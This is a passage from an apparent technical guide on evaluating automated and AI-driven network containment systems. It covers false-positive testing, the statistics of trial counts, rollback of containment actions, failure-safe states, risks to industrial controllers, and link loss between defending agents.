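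Repeating a test was even harder. In early trials, the leftover alerts described earlier made Defender intervene so much that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush then wrote a cleanup routine that closes old alerts, releases isolated machines and resets risk scores, though someone still had to release contained users by hand. Even so, in the last pair of trials, automatic containment events rose from 71 in the baseline to 924 in the next test, although the Cisco model had only chosen to leave one protection off. NodeZero doesn't take exactly the same path each time, so variation in the attack may explain part of the increase.

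With swings that large, a single before-and-after comparison is almost useless. Testers can alternate the old and new settings over many runs, and also run a reference test whose settings never change. If the reference results shift tenfold, a similar shift under the new settings is no evidence that the settings caused it. Prinos and Brush switched off part of Defender's cloud-based protection, which removes one source of change but also makes the product less like the one customers run.

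### Ordinary work that looks like an attack

A realistic test needs the kinds of legitimate work that a containment system is most likely to misjudge.

| Activity | Why it can look like an attack | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators' remote tools | Intruders also use remote desktop, PsExec and WMI to run commands on other machines | One administrator fixes a fault on 30 machines in ten minutes |
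| Backups | One account reads almost every file and copies it elsewhere at night | A full backup, then a restore that overwrites thousands of files |
| Migrations | A program renames, copies and deletes files in bulk | A move between file servers while people are using both |
| Patching | New programs appear on hundreds of machines, services stop and machines restart | The monthly cycle, and an emergency patch outside it |
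| Failovers | Traffic suddenly moves to a machine that is usually quiet | A switch to the standby database and back |
| Peak load | Logins jump, and slow services cause repeated attempts | Month-end payroll or a large sale |
| Authorised security testing | The techniques are those of a real attacker | A vulnerability scan and a scheduled penetration test |

Some of these should overlap, since an emergency patch can easily fall on payroll day. For security testing, the organisation has to decide the right response beforehand. An exemption for the vulnerability scanner should cover only the agreed hours and targets, in case an attacker takes over the scanner.

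The precision measured in a test depends largely on the mix of legitimate and malicious activity. The *ARENA* intrusion came with three legitimate events that set off the same rules as the attack, and the simple agent flagged all three along with the five real attack steps, for a precision of 62%. With the same agent and attack, precision was 100% when Barbieri and colleagues left out the legitimate events and 29% when they repeated each one four times. Testers should therefore report how often the system acts on each kind of activity, then estimate precision from how often each kind occurs on their own network. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing simulated users on real logs where possible.

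Public product tests include some benign work, but not much. The non-profit MITRE runs evaluations based on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques. In 2024 it added background noise to them and began to track false positives, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

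One of the seven protection tests in MITRE's 2025 round consisted entirely of harmless activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three of the 11 vendors, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked some of it. CrowdStrike (2025) advertises zero false positives from the same round. Microsoft didn't take part, so the round provides no outside check on Defender. MITRE dropped a test in which an attacker tampered with the trust between login systems, because it was too hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration. An organisation that designs its own test may have the same problem, and should decide which actions count as legitimate before it sees how the system responds.

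AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) includes five benign administrative scenarios. The lab keeps them secret unless a product fails one, so that vendors can't prepare. Its example of ambiguous activity is a scheduled task that runs a script from a shared folder on the domain controller, which may be routine in one company and an intrusion in another. Bitdefender's product raised an alert in one scenario, but a product can raise alerts in three of the five and still earn the certificate. That threshold may be acceptable for alerts that an analyst will read, but it would be far too loose for automatic containment. The lab also runs products in detection-only mode, so the test doesn't show what they would have blocked or isolated.

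### How many clean trials

If a system's true error rate is *p*, the probability that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no mistakes are observed, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would have produced at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

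| Trials without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A product that passed all five of AV-Comparatives' benign scenarios could still misjudge nearly half of such situations. In the *PocketAgents* trials, no model requested a forbidden action in 18 runs, but even if the runs had been independent, the true rate of such requests could have been as high as 15%.

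A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a mistake rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials. Testers should fix the number of trials beforehand and count all of them. A system that errs 5% of the time has a 21% chance of making no mistakes in 30 trials. If testers repeat the batch up to ten times and report the first one without mistakes, its chance of passing rises to 91%.

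In shadow mode, counting days is often easier. If the system makes no wrong proposals in 30 days, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/30 per day, or one every ten days, which would be about 36 wrong containments a year. That rate might be tolerable on a clerk's workstation.

The same arithmetic applies to precision. Showing that it is above 99% takes 299 consecutive containments of real threats, which would take 25 years for an organisation with one real containment a month. But few decisions require 99%. The threshold for the payment server in the earlier example was 40%, and four correct containments in a row on the live network would show that precision is above that.

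A range is too slow to run tens of thousands of trials. Each KTH episode took two hours, plus half an hour for the network to settle, so 30,000 of them would occupy one range for more than eight years. Evidence about very rare errors has to come from simulation, replay or shadow mode, leaving the range for effects that those methods can't show.

Even averages need more trials than they usually get. The KTH study ran about 30 episodes for each automated defender, split between two attackers, with and without users, so each average comes from roughly eight episodes. Against the exploratory attacker with users present, the better agent's average cost was 2,278 points lower than that of doing nothing. But its results varied so much that the 95% margin of error on eight episodes is about 4,000 points, so the apparent advantage could be luck. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would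 take about 35 episodes, or nearly four days of range time.

### Why repeated runs add so little

All these calculations assume independent trials, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. The KTH agents were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same action. Replaying one log to such an agent 300 times counts as only one trial. Language models vary from run to run, so repeating a scenario shows how consistently they handle it, but not how they handle other scenarios. A model that mistakes database failovers for attacks could still respond correctly to a backup in all 1,000 runs.

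Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are as different as runs of separate scenarios and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs of each scenario and *n* runs in total, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

A test that runs 10 scenarios 30 times each without an error produces 300 clean runs. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is 0.5, these are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 14%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 10 trials, and the bound is 26%. Because ρ cannot be estimated from a clean record, a cautious tester counts scenarios instead of runs.

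Test scenarios have to differ in ways that affect the system's performance. Nyberg and colleagues randomly removed up to three machines from the network before each episode, and this made no significant difference to any defender's score. Changing the attacker's strategy had the largest effect on every defender. Testing on thirty slightly different networks against the same attacker may therefore reveal little more than testing on one. For agents that learn by reinforcement, Hicks and colleagues call for several training runs from different random starting points, because one good agent may be the result of chance. An organisation that deploys one trained agent needs to test only that agent, but it can't assume that a retrained copy will behave the same way.

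With a budget of 300 runs and ρ at 0.5, running 100 scenarios three times each is equivalent to about 150 independent trials, and if there were no failures, the bound would fall to 2%. Three runs per scenario are enough to detect a system that often responds differently to the same scenario, but not one that does so once in fifty runs.

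## Can each action be undone in time?

Tests of a practical size can't rule out an error rate of several per cent, so a containment system will sometimes act wrongly after it goes live. The harm from each mistake depends largely on how quickly people can undo the action.

Undoing an action means restoring the service it interrupted as well as reversing the command. Suppose the system isolates the payroll server by mistake at 15:00, and an analyst releases it at 15:20. The server gets its network connection back within seconds. But the payroll program stopped trying to reach its database at 15:02 and won't try again until someone restarts it, which a technician does at 16:10. If the bank accepts salary files only until 16:00, the staff get paid a day late, even though the analyst released the server 40 minutes before the deadline.

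Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on a deadline. SecODD's reversible state already includes a time limit, which should cover the time until the service works again. For the payroll server, the limit was an hour that afternoon, but the day after payday it might have been a week.

### What comes back

Some effects are permanent. Others cannot be reversed exactly and need a compensating step to make up for the damage, such as restoring a deleted file from last night's backup.

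| Action | Exact reversal | Compensating step | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | Network access returns | Restart programs that gave up on their connections | Transfers in progress, missed deadlines |
| Block an address | The firewall rule goes | Ask senders to resend | Messages that senders tried only once |
| Disable an account | The account works again | Rerun the jobs that failed under it | Deadlines those jobs missed |
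| Revoke a session | None | The user logs in again | Half-finished forms and transactions |
| End a process | None | Start the program again and repair its data | Anything it held only in memory |
| Quarantine a file | The file usually returns to its place | Restart programs that needed it | Work those programs failed to do |
| Delete a file | None | Restore a backup | Changes since the backup |

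Microsoft Defender has a button for releasing an isolated machine, but it works only if the release command reaches the machine. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that machines that use a web proxy might not recover from full isolation, and that a machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN loses contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated. Microsoft provides a script that forces a release, but each copy works on one machine, expires after three days and supports only certain versions of Windows 10 and 11. Isolating a Hyper-V server, which hosts virtual machines, also cuts off every machine it hosts, so staff may have to check twenty services after one release.

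Databases need particular care because a standby may take over when the main server is isolated, leaving the old server with outdated records when it returns. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and IT systems, warns that changing which copy of a database is the main one can disrupt the order and consistency of data. Reconnecting the old server without first updating its records could do more damage than the isolation did.

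When Defender contains a user, it logs off the user's remote desktop sessions and ends every process in them. Undoing the containment restores access but not those processes. Microsoft says that a security team can undo all of attack disruption's automatic actions. The team can reverse the commands, but that doesn't restore everything they interrupted. Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* lists seven actions that have an undo button, including isolating a device, stopping a service and quarantining a file, but ending a process is not one of them.

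Even quarantine is not always reversible. Microsoft warns that a quarantined file from a shared network folder may be unrecoverable because the login that gave access to it has expired. It also says that nobody can undo actions taken through Live Response, a remote command line on which analysts can run scripts. A script can do almost anything, so no single button could reverse every script. An organisation that gives a language-model agent a remote command line should treat whatever the agent does there as irreversible, unless the agent can run only scripts with tested reversals.

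### The rollback test

In a rollback test, testers cause a wrong containment on purpose and time the recovery.

1. They record the prior state, including the target's firewall rules, running services, open connections and waiting jobs, and the status of its accounts. They also complete a typical user's task, such as paying for a test order, and note how long it takes.
2. They trigger the containment under load, while simulated users are working and a long job is half done. An idle server has little to lose and will nearly always recover well.
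3. They confirm that the containment took effect, since otherwise there is nothing to recover from.
4. An analyst declares the action mistaken. In some runs the analyst should have to work this out from the usual evidence, because that may take longer than everything else.
5. The analyst reverses the action with the permissions of whoever would be on duty at night.
6. Testers compare the target with the record from the first step and explain every difference.
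7. They repeat the user's task from an ordinary machine and check that it works at its normal speed.
8. They wait for the next backup and other scheduled jobs to run, because a service account can fail hours later.

The fifth step can fail if the analyst on duty lacks the required role. Undoing Defender's containment of a user requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises organisations to keep for emergencies, so a night analyst probably doesn't have it. In Defender for Business, the product for smaller companies, Microsoft says the Security Administrator role is enough.

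Testers should time each stage separately. The invented figures below show how the payment server in the earlier example might have taken 50 minutes to restore.

| Stage | Minutes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice that payments have stopped | 6 | 6 |
| An analyst decides that the containment was wrong | 18 | 24 |
| The release command arrives and traffic resumes | 3 | 27 |
| Technicians restart failed programs | 15 | 42 |
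| A test payment succeeds | 8 | 50 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a three-minute rollback here. Even an instant release would save only those three minutes, but alerting the payments team when the isolation happens could save most of the first six minutes and some of the next 18.

If 20 independent rollbacks all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The slowest rollbacks matter more than the average, because an action counts as reversible only if nearly every rollback finishes before the deadline.

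### Ways a reversal can go wrong

A containment action may take effect in several places, and the reversal has to reach all of them. When Defender disables an account that a company keeps both in its own directory and in Microsoft's cloud directory, it disables both copies. If the rollback restores only one, the user may be able to log in to a workstation but not open email. To contain a device, Defender instructs the other protected machines to block its traffic, and that instruction can take up to five minutes to spread. A machine that was off when the device was released might still block its traffic after starting up. Testers should provoke both failures and check that the system reports an incomplete rollback.

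The action log is poor evidence of a complete rollback. Microsoft says Defender's Action center records past actions but not whether they are still in force. A separate status column, still in preview, shows whether each containment is active or inactive.

Commands can also arrive twice or late, because software resends a command when it gets no reply. A command is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. Disabling an account is idempotent, but saving its prior state may not be. The second time, the system may save "disabled" as the state to restore, so the undo leaves the user locked out. Testers should send every containment and reversal command twice. They should also test an account that was disabled before the system acted, such as a former employee's, because the undo must not reopen it.

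If a workstation is off when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender retries for up to three days. If an analyst dismisses the alert on Friday night but nobody cancels the pending command, the clerk who uses it could still lose network access on Monday morning. Testers can reproduce this by turning off one workstation before sending the isolation command, then turning it back on after dismissing the alert.

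The order of reversals matters when a system undoes an action by restoring a saved copy of the settings. Suppose a firewall starts with the rules *R*. The system saves *R* and adds a mistaken block, *a*. It then saves *R* + *a* and adds a correct block, *b*, against a real attacker. If an analyst undoes *a* by restoring *R*, block *b* disappears too and the attacker gets back in. If the analyst later undoes *b* by restoring *R* + *a*, the mistaken block comes back. Deleting only the rule that each action added works in either order.

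Dependencies also affect the order in which staff should undo actions. If the system has isolated a server and disabled the account that its main program uses, staff should restore the account first. Otherwise the program starts, fails to log in and may stop trying. Defender lets staff undo several actions together only if they are of the same type, so staff have to choose the order themselves.

### Undoing a correct containment

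An analyst can wrongly decide that a containment was a mistake, and Microsoft warns that releasing a machine too early could let an attacker resume. To measure this risk, testers leave a simulated attacker on a contained machine, release the machine, and record how far the attacker gets before the system contains the machine again. They should also release a healthy machine that still looks suspicious. If the system isolates it again a minute later, the analyst has no working way to undo a mistaken containment.

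Restoring one harmless file can have a similar effect. The command Microsoft gives for this restores every custom-blocked file that Defender quarantined on the machine in the past 30 days, including any that are real malware.

Other software may undo a containment action without anyone deciding to. Microsoft gives the example of a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an enabled account. During an attack, it could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled. Both would be working as designed, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. Testers should disable a test account, leave it through at least one full cycle of every program that manages accounts, and check that it stays disabled. Similarly, Defender's isolation of a Linux machine ends if an administrator adds or changes a rule in the machine's own firewall.

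### What researchers have measured

Bilal and colleagues looked for evidence of rollback in work published up to 28 August 2026. They found 13 language-model systems that researchers had evaluated on network or IT operations. Eight could only read data, and five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. None had an independently assessed rollback mechanism. Few of these systems do security work, but restarting services and changing network settings carry much the same risks as containment.

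Instead of a single rollback rate, Bilal and colleagues propose four measurements:

- the share of harmful changes that trigger a rollback;
- the share of healthy changes that trigger one unnecessarily;
- the share of triggered rollbacks that finish;
- the time from trigger to recovery.

They illustrate these measurements with an invented test of 40 network changes, half of them with a deliberate fault, and a recovery deadline of 60 seconds. If 18 of the 20 faulty changes and 2 of the 20 healthy ones trigger a rollback, the first two measurements are 90% and 10%. The overall rollback rate of 50% would be meaningless because it mixes correct rollbacks with mistaken ones.

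The same test suits any system that reverses its own containments, with wrong containments as the harmful changes and correct containments as the healthy ones. At those rates, a system in the invented month at the start would lift 45 of its 50 wrong containments and release about two real attackers from its 18 correct ones. Both rates are very uncertain because each comes from only 20 runs. The 95% interval is 68% to 99% for reversing harmful changes and 1% to 32% for reversing healthy ones.

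*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), published in September, shows how much can remain untested. It describes a system for catching intruders who move between machines with stolen logins. The system has three safeguards for reversibility. When acting alone, it may take only reversible actions. For each action it proposes, it must also prepare a reversal script that an analyst can run from the incident ticket with one click. Before any containment, it tries the action in a replica of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server.

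These ideas are sensible, but the experiments tested none of them. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how quickly the system loads login records, raises an alert and gets a recommendation to the analyst's screen, and how accurately it identifies attacks. On the last eight days of a public dataset from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the system found 87% of the attacks with 91% precision. The recommendation took a median of 6.3 seconds, not including time for a person to approve it. Through reinforcement learning, the system learned to choose among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, but not among containment actions.

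Vallabhaneni and colleagues also give inconsistent rules for approval. In one passage, they let the system carry out reversible actions automatically once a second language model has checked the reasoning. In another, they require a person to approve any change to the infrastructure. They also class disconnecting a host as irreversible, although Defender has a button to reverse it. Treating it as irreversible may be right for a payroll server near its deadline, but it would stop the system from isolating a clerk's workstation at night. Each action therefore needs a separate reversibility entry for each type of machine.

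Prepared undo scripts need their own tests, because nobody knows whether a script works until someone runs it. A script also reflects how things stood when the system wrote it, so it will turn an account back on even if a manager has since disabled it for another reason. It should therefore check that the current state is the one the containment left, and stop if it isn't.

### Timers that undo an action

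An analyst may be asleep or busy when the system makes a mistake, so some containments should end automatically. Defender releases a contained user within five days. It also lifts its automatic isolation of workstations after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. A confirm-or-revert timer instead undoes the change unless someone confirms it before the deadline.

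Juniper, which makes network equipment, offers such a timer through a command called "commit confirmed", described in its *Commit the Configuration*. Suppose an engineer changes the firewall rules on a distant router and enters the command. The router checks the syntax, puts the new rules into effect and starts a countdown, ten minutes by default. If everything works, the engineer enters "commit" before the time is up, and the rules stay. If the new rules have cut off the engineer's connection, the engineer can't confirm them, so the router goes back to its previous configuration and notifies everyone who is logged in. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the same timer for software that manages routers, so a containment system could use it too.

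The countdown runs on the router, so the rollback works even when nobody can reach the router. But people forget to confirm changes they want to keep, and the router then undoes them. In NANOG's *junos config commit question*, a discussion among network operators, one engineer describes keeping an egg timer by the keyboard as a reminder. An analyst with twenty containments to confirm is likely to miss some too.

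A missed confirmation can be much more serious for a containment system than for a router. The router goes back to a configuration that was working ten minutes earlier, whereas an expired containment restores the situation in which the system saw signs of an attack. If the attack was real, the attacker is connected again. Malware on an isolated machine can wait for the containment to expire, and an attacker who knows about a five-day limit can time an attack for a week's holiday.

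The *C*/(*C* + *L*) rule also determines whether a containment should end or continue when nobody has answered. *C* is the cost of keeping a healthy machine contained until an analyst can look at it, and *L* is the damage a real attacker would do if released before then. Suppose the payment server loses $3,000 for each minute offline, and releasing a real attacker would cost $300,000. If an analyst is ten minutes away, *C* is $30,000, and the containment should continue if the probability of a real attack exceeds 9%. If the analyst is three hours away, *C* is $540,000 and the threshold rises to 64%. At a probability of 50%, the server is worth keeping contained if an analyst will arrive within 100 minutes. For the clerk's workstation, at $1 a minute and with $40,000 at stake, a three-hour wait gives a threshold below 0.5%, so it should nearly always stay isolated until morning.

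The system can reduce the risk from both errors by calling a second person before the timer runs out. It can also replace full isolation with a narrower restriction, such as blocking only the ports the suspected attacker was using. Each renewal should require new evidence, or one false alarm could keep a healthy server offline indefinitely.

Testers should let a timer expire on a healthy machine and on one with a simulated attacker still present, and record what happens in the next hour. They should also send a confirmation in the last few seconds of the countdown, and restart the machine halfway through it. A machine that keeps crashing might never be released if the timer starts again after every restart, and it could stay isolated for good if a restart cancels the timer.

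## What should it do when it fails or loses contact?

A timer helps when the system is working but nobody responds to it. But the system can also crash, or lose its link to the machines it has contained. It then needs a safe state, a predefined low-risk condition to fall back on. A condition that is harmless in an office may be dangerous in a chemical plant, so an organisation needs to choose a safe state for each part of its network.

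### Four fallbacks in three places

The table compares four possible fallbacks for a system that fails while some of its blocks are in force.

| | Release every block | Keep blocks, add none | Block everything | Advise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | A contained attacker gets back in | Wrongly isolated staff wait longer | Everyone stops work | Analysts contain machines by hand, slowly at night |
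| Hospital laboratory results | Ransomware may reach the results server | A mistaken block keeps delaying results | No ward receives results electronically | Analysts can ask the wards before acting |
| Industrial controller | An attacker may regain a route to the controller | Operators may stay cut off from it | The controller loses remote readings and commands | Engineers decide while ordinary automation keeps running |

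Returning to the advisory state is only a partial answer, because it doesn't settle what happens to the blocks already in force, and a system that has crashed can't give advice.

In the office, it is usually best to keep existing blocks and add none, because making a clerk wait until morning does less harm than letting an attacker back in. The hospital would do better to keep most blocks but let staff on site release any that delay results, without needing the failed system. It should also keep a narrow route from the laboratory to the wards, which the system can never block. For the controller, the system should add no blocks, and the plant's engineers should decide what to do about each existing one.

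One hospital building can need all three answers. According to the American Hospital Association, hospitals also run industrial systems for ventilation, door access, alarms and life safety. Blocking a ventilation controller could overheat the room with the laboratory's server.

Releasing everything also lets an attacker get free by crashing the system. Suppose there is an even chance that a contained machine holds a real attacker. If the system crashes during 1% of false alarms but 10% of real attacks, because some attackers crash it deliberately, then a crash raises the probability of a real attack from 50% to 91% (0.10/(0.10 + 0.01)), which is a reason to keep the block.

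Several controls in SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deal with failure. SC-24 requires a system to fail to a known state and preserve specified information. SI-17 requires fail-safe procedures for specified failures, and CP-12 requires a restricted safe mode under specified conditions. The organisation fills in the details of all three. SC-7(18), however, favours blocking, because it requires that a firewall or similar device not leave the system in an insecure state when it fails. NIST also publishes a version of the catalogue adapted to industrial equipment, which the general controls may not suit.

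A containment system should preserve information across restarts, including every block in force, the reason for it and how to undo it. If the system restarts with an empty memory, nobody may know which blocks to lift, and its count of containments goes back to zero. With a cap of three, it could then isolate three more machines. Testers should crash the system when it has reached its cap, restart it and request one more containment, which the enforcing program should refuse.

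### Why cutting a controller's link can be dangerous

An industrial controller operates equipment such as pumps and valves using readings from sensors wired directly to it, and it may receive other readings over the network. Suppose a controller fills a 100-cubic-metre tank and gets the water level from a sensor attached to another controller. A containment system cuts the link between the two controllers when the tank holds 70 cubic metres. If the first controller keeps using its last reading, and the pump adds 3 cubic metres a minute with the outlet closed, the tank overflows after ten minutes.

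A better controller would detect the missing readings within seconds and stop the pump. Stopping the pump is the right fallback for this tank, but it could be disastrous if the pump cooled a reactor. The engineers who know each process should therefore choose its fallback, and the containment system must not override their choice.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment, says that cutting the power to some industrial systems may be impossible or inadvisable. It suggests having them fail to a known state and following emergency procedures instead.

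Isolating the network around a controller also has risks. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four other departments and agencies, warns that aggressive isolation can cause safety incidents or stop production. It advises security teams to work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. The tank can run in isolation for less than ten minutes, so an analyst who takes twenty minutes to review a block is too slow.

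The guide contrasts two cases. If an attacker compromises the safety network, shutting the plant down early may limit the harm to financial loss. If the attacker has compromised an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the plant may do better to keep running. To tell these cases apart, a containment system needs to know what the compromised machine does as well as how strong the alert is.

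*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on an electricity substation. The attacker sends malicious commands to protection relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect an electrical fault. The defence system can isolate parts of the network, reroute control traffic and block outside addresses within milliseconds. It may not change the relays' logic or operate a physical switch without a person's permission.

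This boundary is sensible because a relay can usually respond to a local fault without the network. But network actions can still leave operators unable to see the substation, so an action isn't safe just because it is limited to the network. Yazdinejad and colleagues use the case to argue that human approval may come too late, but they did not test how often such a system would isolate a healthy substation.

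CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies in six other countries, is more cautious. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment without a person in the loop. Owners should be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual operation, set performance thresholds for doing so, and document how to bypass a failed AI system. The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, which can include cutting a controller's link.

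Manual operation is a safe state only if staff can still run the plant by hand. According to the same principles, staff who rely on AI may lose that skill, so the test should include a shift of manual operation.

### False alarms that stop a plant

Process engineers have long dealt with a similar problem. Many plants have a safety system, separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts equipment down when it detects danger. A shutdown when there is no danger is called a spurious trip. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industry, requires designers to specify both how reliably the system must respond to danger and the maximum rate of spurious trips. A spurious trip loses production, and stopping and restarting a plant is itself hazardous.

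Designers often reduce both errors by combining sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 10% chance of a false signal during a harmless disturbance and a 2% chance of missing real danger. If the sensors' errors are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule for shutting down | Chance of a spurious trip | Chance of missing real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 2% |
| Either of two sensors | 19% | 0.04% |
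| Both of two sensors | 1% | 4% |
| Any two of three sensors | 2.8% | 0.12% |

The last rule improves on a single sensor in both respects. A containment system could likewise require two of three signs of attack before it isolates an operator's workstation, provided the signs are independent.

Safety systems also have an advantage over containment because their designers know in advance which physical state is safe for each piece of equipment. Isolating a controller may remove information that keeps the equipment safe. CISA's AI principles list false alarms from AI as a possible cause of both downtime and safety incidents.

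### Four kinds of lost contact

A system can lose contact in four places, and the best response differs for each. The time limits in the table are examples for an office network.

| Lost link | Authority that remains | Time limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors to decision-maker | Keep blocks, but start none that depend on the missing data | Data older than 2 minutes can't justify a new block | Cut the feed, then delay it, then replay old records |
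| Decision-maker to enforcement point | EDR software keeps its restrictions and may stop processes that match a few fixed rules | An undelivered command expires after 5 minutes | Cut the link before a command arrives, and again just before the acknowledgement |
| Operators to system | Isolate ordinary workstations under a lower cap | 15 minutes, then advice only | Cut the operators' console during a simulated attack |
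| One defending agent to another | Act only in its own zone and within its own share of the cap | A borrowed share expires after 10 minutes | Split the network and make both DNS servers look infected |

When sensor data stops, the system can't tell whether a machine is off, its network has failed or an attacker has disabled its EDR software. It should call an analyst. Old data that keeps arriving is harder to detect than missing data, so testers should replay old records as well as cut the feed.

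If the decision-maker sends an isolation command and then loses its link to the enforcement point, it doesn't know whether the machine is isolated. It should record the result as unknown and count the machine towards the cap until it can check. Recording a success could leave an attacker connected, while recording a failure could let the system exceed its cap.

CISA's zero trust guide notes that most EDR products rely on a connection to the vendor's servers, which isolated industrial plants often prohibit. Testers should therefore cut the whole site off from the vendor's service and see which local protections still work.

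The system may still be working when operators lose contact with it. If it stops acting at once, an attacker can disable the defence by cutting off the console, but if it carries on as before, nobody can correct it. In an office, a reasonable compromise is to let it keep acting for a short period with fewer permissions. In an industrial plant, it should stop taking new actions immediately. A system that depends on supervision should also prompt a person to reply, because the console can be connected with nobody watching it.

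Loss of contact between defending agents can defeat a shared cap. Suppose, as before, that a company's cap allows the system to isolate only one of its two DNS servers. Two agents lose contact, each sees that none is isolated, and each isolates a different server. To prevent this, the organisation can divide the cap *K* among the agents beforehand so that

*K*₁ + *K*₂ + … ≤ *K*

For the DNS servers, one agent gets a share of one and the other gets zero. The agents can lend shares to each other while they are in contact. If the first agent lends its share for ten minutes and then loses contact, it must wait ten minutes from the start of the loan, plus an allowance for differences between their clocks, before using the share. The drawback is that an agent with no share can't isolate an infected DNS server until contact returns or a person intervenes.

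### The Facebook outage

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for several hours. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the cause to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports the company's explanation that, during routine maintenance, a command meant to measure available capacity disconnected the whole backbone. A bug prevented an audit tool from stopping the command.

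Then an automatic fallback made the outage worse. When Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, they withdrew their own route announcements, which told the rest of the internet how to reach them. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could use them to find Facebook's services. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says it looked as if someone had pulled out the data centres' cables all at once.

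The fallback makes sense when one DNS site loses its connection to the data centres, because that site may give out-of-date answers and users are better off reaching another. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list pointed out that it makes much less sense when every site registers a lost connection. If ten sites lose contact independently 1% of the time, they will almost never all do so together, but one backbone failure can disconnect all ten.

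The fallback added a second failure to the original one, which it did not cause. Keeping the DNS servers reachable would not have reconnected the data centres. A safer rule would let a site withdraw only after checking that enough other sites still answer, and would have the last few sites keep serving old answers for a limited time.

A containment system could make the same mistake if workstations isolate themselves whenever they lose contact with the management server. Designers may choose this rule because attackers often try to disable security software. If a faulty update stops the server, every workstation isolates itself, and the server that could release them is down. The system would still pass a test that unplugs one workstation, so testers need to switch off the shared server and watch all the workstations.

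### Restricted messages in CAGE Challenge 4

Researchers have mostly studied contact between defending agents by limiting how much information the agents can send each other. The best-known example is *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The competition opened in February 2024.

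Competitors had to protect a simulated military base that coordinates drones. Five agents defended different parts of the network, and each could send the others only eight bits per step, enough for 256 different messages. The competitors decided what the bits meant. Which zones should be connected changed as the mission moved through its phases. For example, when mission A was active, its operational zone was supposed to disconnect from all the others.

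The scoring penalised the same defensive action more heavily at a critical time. The penalty for a user's failed work in that zone was 1 point before the mission and 10 during it. Restoring a machine took five steps, during which its user couldn't work, so one restoration could lose up to 5 points before the mission and up to 50 during it.

However, no firewall rule could block the agents' messages, so the challenge tested limited communication and changing network policies, but not the loss of contact between defenders.

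Later work found several uses for the few bits available. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), agents used them to identify machines that had touched a decoy. This worked somewhat better than sending nothing, though each agent could mostly defend its own zone without help. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) proposed that agents use five bits to identify whose network an attack came from and two to show how severe their own situation was, and that they also report whether they were free to act.

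Very short messages may be enough for agents to coordinate. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), agents that learned to send one-bit messages outperformed agents trained with QMix, a method that uses information about the whole network during training. Longer messages did not improve the results. This is encouraging for defence over poor links, but the one-bit messages always arrived, so the result may not hold where agents need detailed messages that could be lost.

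*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (October 2026) includes a more realistic set of link failures. Its language-model teams defend a perimeter rather than a computer network, but the test design would also apply to one. Defenders exchange messages every tenth of a second under three conditions. In the first, each exchange has an independent 30% chance of failing. In the second, failures come in bursts. Each round, a working link has a 15% chance of turning bad and a bad link has a 30% chance of recovering, and bad links lose 90% of exchanges. In the third, defenders can contact only those nearby and must pass messages along.

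The first two conditions both lose 30% of exchanges in the long run, but long interruptions are much more common in the second. The chance that a given run of five exchanges all fail is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, with independent losses. With bursts it is 0.3 × 0.63⁴, or 4.7%, nearly twenty times higher. A system that falls back after half a second of silence would therefore do so far more often on the second link. Testers should vary the length of interruptions as well as the average loss. They should also repeat identical losses in matched runs, as the study does, so that a difference between two defenders isn't just luck.

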